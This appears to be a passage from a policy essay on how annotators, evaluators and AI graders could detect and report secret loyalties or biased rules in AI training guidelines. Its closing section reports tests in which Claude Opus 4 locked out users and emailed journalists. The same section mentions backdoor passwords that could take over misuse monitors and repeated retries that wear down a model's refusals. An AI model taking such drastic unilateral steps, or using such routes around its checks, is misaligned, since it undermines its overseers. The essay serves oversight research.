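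The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, doesn't create a reporting channel for staff or contractors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should monitor a model's alignment during training, so a secret loyalty arguably falls within their scope. The committee is supposed to hear from the company's own teams and the auditors, but the accord doesn't call for it to hear from the people who apply the guidelines.

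According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have since agreed that by 31 December each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting. These steps are all voluntary, and none concerns whistleblowing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they could still add a whistleblowing channel.

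In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a think tank concerned with advanced AI, asked the administration for an industry whistleblower programme to encourage AI development free from "engineered social agendas". That phrase would cover a rule favouring a minister. But the programme it recommended was specifically for reporting signs that people were losing control of AI, or negligence that threatened Americans.

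The annotator in Nairobi does have one official way to reach the developer. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish, with each new model, a way for any "natural person" to contact them. The annotator could use it to ask whether the rule about the minister was genuine. The developer wouldn't have to reply, and the law wouldn't protect the annotator for asking.

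## Changes that would make detection and reporting easier

Legislators could protect more kinds of report, but companies control many of the obstacles to reporting. A developer decides whether to tell annotators whose model they are training, explain the rules they are given, and answer their questions about those rules. Several useful changes would cost very little, but a chief executive could weaken most of them, so they would protect better against a rogue employee or vendor than against the company's leaders.

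### Something to compare a rule with

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish behaviour documents that annotators can compare with a guideline, and Forethought recommends that AI developers share information about theirs. But an annotator can't tell from a long document which part of it a particular rule is meant to implement. Developers could cite the relevant passage beside each line of a guideline, much as a regulation cites the act that authorises it. Whoever wrote the line about the finance minister would have to leave the citation blank, which thousands of readers could see, or cite a general passage about respect. An annotator could then ask why the passage applies to the minister but not to the minister's rivals.

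References take time to write, and developers would have to keep dated copies of old versions of the behaviour document, because a guideline may be based on one of them. A bigger risk is that developers respond by promising less. They can write the document so loosely that almost any rule fits it, and they have a legal incentive to do so because a vague promise is hard to break.

The comparison also requires annotators to know who the client is. DataWorks told its workers who the client was, and they used the information to win new terms. A developer worried about competitors could explain the purpose of a task at the start and reveal its own name when the model goes on sale, when the list of tasks would reveal less to them. An annotator who rated answers in March might learn the client's name in September and could still report the work, though it would be too late to refuse it.

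The stated purpose might be false. Someone who wants favourable answers about the minister can claim that the model has been too harsh. But an auditor can ask for the test results behind that claim, and would have nothing to check if the rule were unexplained. Naming the client has a drawback too, because workers in insecure jobs already try to guess what the client wants and may try harder once they know who it is.

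### A record of changes and approvals

If developers kept a dated record of changes to each guideline, anyone on a project could compare versions, as Politico did with Apple's guidelines. Each entry would include the old and new text, the reason for the change, its author and the people who approved it. Auditors and curation staff would need to see the names, but contractors wouldn't.

The record also has to be hard to alter unnoticed. A common method is to compute a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every later one, so an auditor who holds a recent hash can detect the change.

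Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes tamper-proof tracking of all the data that goes into a model. This would stop an attacker from slipping in unrecorded examples and let auditors search the saved data after training. The note is explicitly rough and doesn't discuss guidelines, but guidelines should be much easier to record than training data because a year of updates might fit in a single folder.

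Requiring several approvals wouldn't take much staff time either. If three people each spent 20 minutes on every update, approving changes to a guideline updated as often as Apple's would take about 70 hours a year. A developer with a hundred such projects would need roughly four full-time staff, or fewer if it required three approvals only for rules that affect a named person, company, party or government.

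If each of the three approvers has a 10% chance of letting a bad rule through, and they judge independently, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. But three signatures offer no more protection than one if the approvers all defer to the chief executive. People can also approve a terrible rule in good faith, as Meta's staff apparently did with its chatbot guide, though signatures still show who was responsible.

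A plotter could avoid the record by secretly replacing the finished model with a different one. Even a perfect history of the guidelines would then describe a model that isn't in use. According to the Forethought note, leading AI companies probably don't yet reliably prevent this kind of replacement.

### A way past the vendor

Annotators usually have to take their questions to the vendor. Keri Lloyd of Article One Advisors, a human rights consultancy, thinks platform workers need, among other things, confidential complaint channels, independent investigators, help in several languages, and a way to take a problem to the buyer and the supplier together (Runyon 2025, *Human Layer of AI*).

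The article is mainly about pay, hours and disturbing material. Involving the vendor makes sense for those complaints, because the vendor pays the workers. Involving the vendor in a question about a rule could be risky, because it might work out who asked and send that person less work. The question should go to the developer without the worker's name.

Microsoft's supplier code already lets suppliers' workers contact the company directly. The main burden of such a reporting line is reading the messages, since workers who flag every strange rule could send dozens of baseless reports for each good one. A change record would also help here, because an annotator could enter a rule's number and immediately see its date, its reason and the part of the behaviour document it implements. Only annotators who weren't satisfied with that information would need an answer from a person.

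A way for annotators to ask the AI company about a rule would work well if a vendor or a junior employee had added it. For example, Surge drew up a list of websites without Anthropic's knowledge, and Anthropic would presumably have wanted to hear about it. But if the chief executive had ordered the rule, the annotator would probably get a reassuring reply. Unresolved questions should therefore go to independent directors or an outside body, although neither can do much without access to the company's records.

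### Workers who organise

A union or workers' association can ask the developer about a rule on a member's behalf, so the question comes from an official rather than a freelancer the developer can drop. It can compare rules from different vendors. It can also bargain for a stated purpose on every project, which is roughly what the DataWorks team did.

In May 2023 more than 150 people whose work had supported Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form an African Content Moderators Union. Many platform workers are isolated, and Runyon points out that gaps in labour law also leave many unprotected. Freelancers may also be spread across a dozen countries, and a vendor can move a project out of the countries where they organise.

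A new union whose members earn $2 an hour would probably, and rightly, focus on pay before politically slanted labelling rules. Members might also share a political outlook and see nothing wrong with a slant that suited them. Organising would therefore help with misuse mostly indirectly, by giving workers people to consult and some protection when they question an instruction.

### Information escrow

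Workers who never meet can combine what they know if someone they trust holds their reports. An information escrow is a service that keeps a confidential report and releases it only on agreed conditions. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed using one mainly for reports of sexual harassment at universities. The first person to complain may face retaliation and disbelief alone, so each person may wait for someone else to go first. Economists call this the penguin problem, after penguins at the edge of an ice floe that each wait for another to dive in, in case there is a killer whale in the water.

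An escrow for annotators could work as follows:

1. An annotator sends the service a report about the minister's rule and asks it to release the report only if someone else files a matching one.
2. The service keeps the report sealed and doesn't tell the annotator whether anyone else has filed.
3. When a second report about the same developer and the same kind of problem arrives, the service releases both to the agreed recipient, such as a regulator or a journalist.
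4. If no match arrives, the report stays sealed. The annotator can still complain openly at any time.

Victims of harassment may also hesitate to report it because they aren't sure it was harassment. Ayres and Unkovic treat this as the subtler of their two reasons, but it is probably the more important one for annotators, who can seldom tell a biased rule from a correction. If their report matches another, they learn that someone else independently found the rule strange.

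Matching reports is even more useful when people hold different fragments. In the earlier example of a bias split between two vendors, neither rule looks bad alone. If an escrow put a report from each vendor side by side, a lawyer could see the pattern in a few minutes. A second copy of the same rule would add much less, because the first already proves that the rule exists.

Suppose that 200 workers have seen a rule and each would file a confidential report with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. The chance of at least two reports is

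1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.91

The two subtractions remove the 1.8% chance that nobody files and the 7.2% chance that exactly one person does. A service that waited for three reports would still release them about 76% of the time. So a small willingness to file confidentially could be enough, even if nobody in the group would be the first to report publicly.

But people who read the same page probably wouldn't decide independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rule looks ordinary to everyone and nobody files a report. Otherwise it looks odd, and each worker has a 4% chance of filing. The average chance that a worker files is still 2%, but the chance of at least two reports falls from 91% to about 50%. A reassuring message in the project chat could have the same effect by discouraging everyone at once.

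Two partisans who dislike a fair rule could also agree to report it, and their reports would look like independent evidence. Ayres and Unkovic argue that an escrow discourages copycat accusations because later complainants don't know about earlier ones, but they acknowledge that this doesn't hold if the complainants collude.

They also simulated a university where professors harass up to four students each. Without an escrow, 10% of victims complain openly. With one, 5% of the victims who would have complained openly use the escrow instead, as do 15% of those who would have stayed silent. The average chance that a harassing professor faces an investigation rises from 27.3% to 31.2%. For a professor who harasses only one student, it falls from 10% to 9.5%, because a few complaints that would have been public now stay in escrow without a match. About 74% of the reports in escrow remain sealed.

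The inputs came from informally asking professors and students what they thought would happen, so the exact results mean little. The more useful finding is that an escrow works best when many people know about the wrongdoing. On the earlier assumptions, a report about a rule that 200 people had seen would go unmatched less than 2% of the time. If only five engineers had seen a filter, even if each had a 20% chance of filing, the chance of at least one report would be about 67%, but the chance of the two or more needed for a match would be only about 26%. Curation staff with strong evidence may therefore do better to see a lawyer at once than to wait for a match.

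### How Psst does it

A non-profit called Psst already runs an escrow for technology workers and government employees. It began accepting submissions on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to CJR's *Whisper Networking* (2025). GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that Psst takes even small disclosures from people who don't want to become full whistleblowers. According to AIWI's *Psst*, a worker can speak to one of the non-profit's lawyers immediately for free, or deposit information and wait. After a match, the lawyers ask each person whether they want advice, so nothing goes to a journalist automatically.

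Jones (2025) reported in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Psst's five employees matched reports by hand, which means depositors have to trust the staff. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab has built prototype tools that would reduce the need for trust. They encrypt each report, split it into fragments and spread these across independent servers, which release them only when enough matching reports have arrived. Two reports match if they have the same company name and type of issue, such as fraud or AI safety.

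Annotators who know a project only by a code name may report the same developer under different names, which could keep an escrow from matching their reports. If the 200 workers in the example used five names for the same developer equally often, the chance that at least one name received two or more reports would be about 66% instead of 91%. An escrow for data workers would need to match reports by the text of the rule or keep a list of which code names belong to which developer.

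Freelancers may also find it harder to prove who they are. The lab's tools can check that someone is using a company's network or has a work email address. In one method, the worker sends an innocent-looking grocery list containing a unique code from the work address, and the email's cryptographic signature shows that the address is genuine. But a freelancer on a platform often has neither a company network nor a company address. Another of the lab's tools certifies, without collecting the user's name, that a LinkedIn profile lists a verified work email. A similar tool could perhaps certify a worker's account page at a vendor.

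Psst's legal help is also limited. AIWI lists Psst's jurisdictions as the United States and the United Kingdom, so the annotator in Nairobi might find a match through Psst and still need a lawyer in Kenya.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An escrow can collect fragments, but someone with access to the company's records still has to investigate them. A few outsiders now have some of that access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions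 in categories agreed in advance.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access that bears on a model's values | Main limit |
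|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Relevant training data and records of interventions in training | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model, and transcripts from its training | One large training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, and transcripts from training | Six weeks |
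| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some evaluators can see training data, but it is less clear whether they can see annotation guidelines. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes source code, training data and technical documentation. Guidelines could count as documentation, but they aren't listed explicitly. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a pledge covering "training pipelines and processes", which is broad enough to include annotation guidelines.

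The evaluators' questions matter as much as their access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI says the team will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. If OpenAI's leaders had ordered the rule about the minister, a model that followed it would be doing what its developer intended, so Apollo's researchers wouldn't be looking for the rule, though they might come across it in the training data.

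An evaluator who found the rule might also struggle to publish it. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where redactions affected them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar redaction rights and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, which would help if the committee were willing to confront the executives.

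Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the approach may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. These are serious limits, but a chief executive who expelled METR just after it asked about the minister would attract attention.

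Evaluators would be more useful if annotators could tell them directly which politician to check. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and it could invite vendors' workers to do the same. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. That would be less of a problem for a tip about a guideline, because Apollo could look for the slant in the training data.

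### AI models as objectors

As AI feedback replaces annotators, an AI grader may be the only one to read a rule before it affects a model. Anthropic's constitution addresses a similar loss of human checks. It notes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and asks Claude to refuse as one of those "many hands". Forethought recommends that AI systems used for AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security, and that several independent groups test whether models follow such rules.

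An AI grader has no job or income to lose. A developer could also have a model check every guideline change by swapping the minister's name for a rival's, which would take a person far longer. But a grader usually has no more information about who approved a rule than an annotator does. A model that refuses an explicit request to create a secret loyalty may still apply a line about warmth towards the minister, especially if it appears among forty ordinary ones. Tests of refusal should therefore include bland rules that give no sign of their purpose.

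Anthropic allows Claude to decline to produce training data for a harmful model, or to ask what the data is for, but not to secretly corrupt the data, for example by mislabelling it. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough.

Some evidence supports that caution. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests in which it gave Claude Opus 4 signs of serious wrongdoing and a prompt telling it to take the initiative. The model often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. A model that did this over an innocent rule about tone could do real harm. But if Claude can only refuse, the person who made the request may be the only one who learns of its objection.

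Someone whose instruction is refused by a model can try again. If the model refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that it will comply at least once. These attempts leave only log entries, which are no use unless somebody else reads them, whereas asking 22 engineers would create 22 potential witnesses. Using many AI graders doesn't help much, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A developer could send refusals to an outside evaluator automatically, though this would produce many false alarms.

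A more basic objection is that whoever controls a model's training also controls whether it refuses instructions. A chief executive could train the refusals away or use a version that never had them. Forethought also warns of a hidden password that makes a model follow any instruction. An attacker could use it to take over the models that monitor for misuse.

Removing a model's refusals still takes extra training, and as long as people run that training, one of them might ask why anyone wants it. An outside evaluator could also keep a fixed copy of an older model, which the chief executive couldn't retrain, and use it to check each guideline change. This would be only a partial remedy, because the copy might miss a subtle rule and the developer would still have to hand over the real guidelines.
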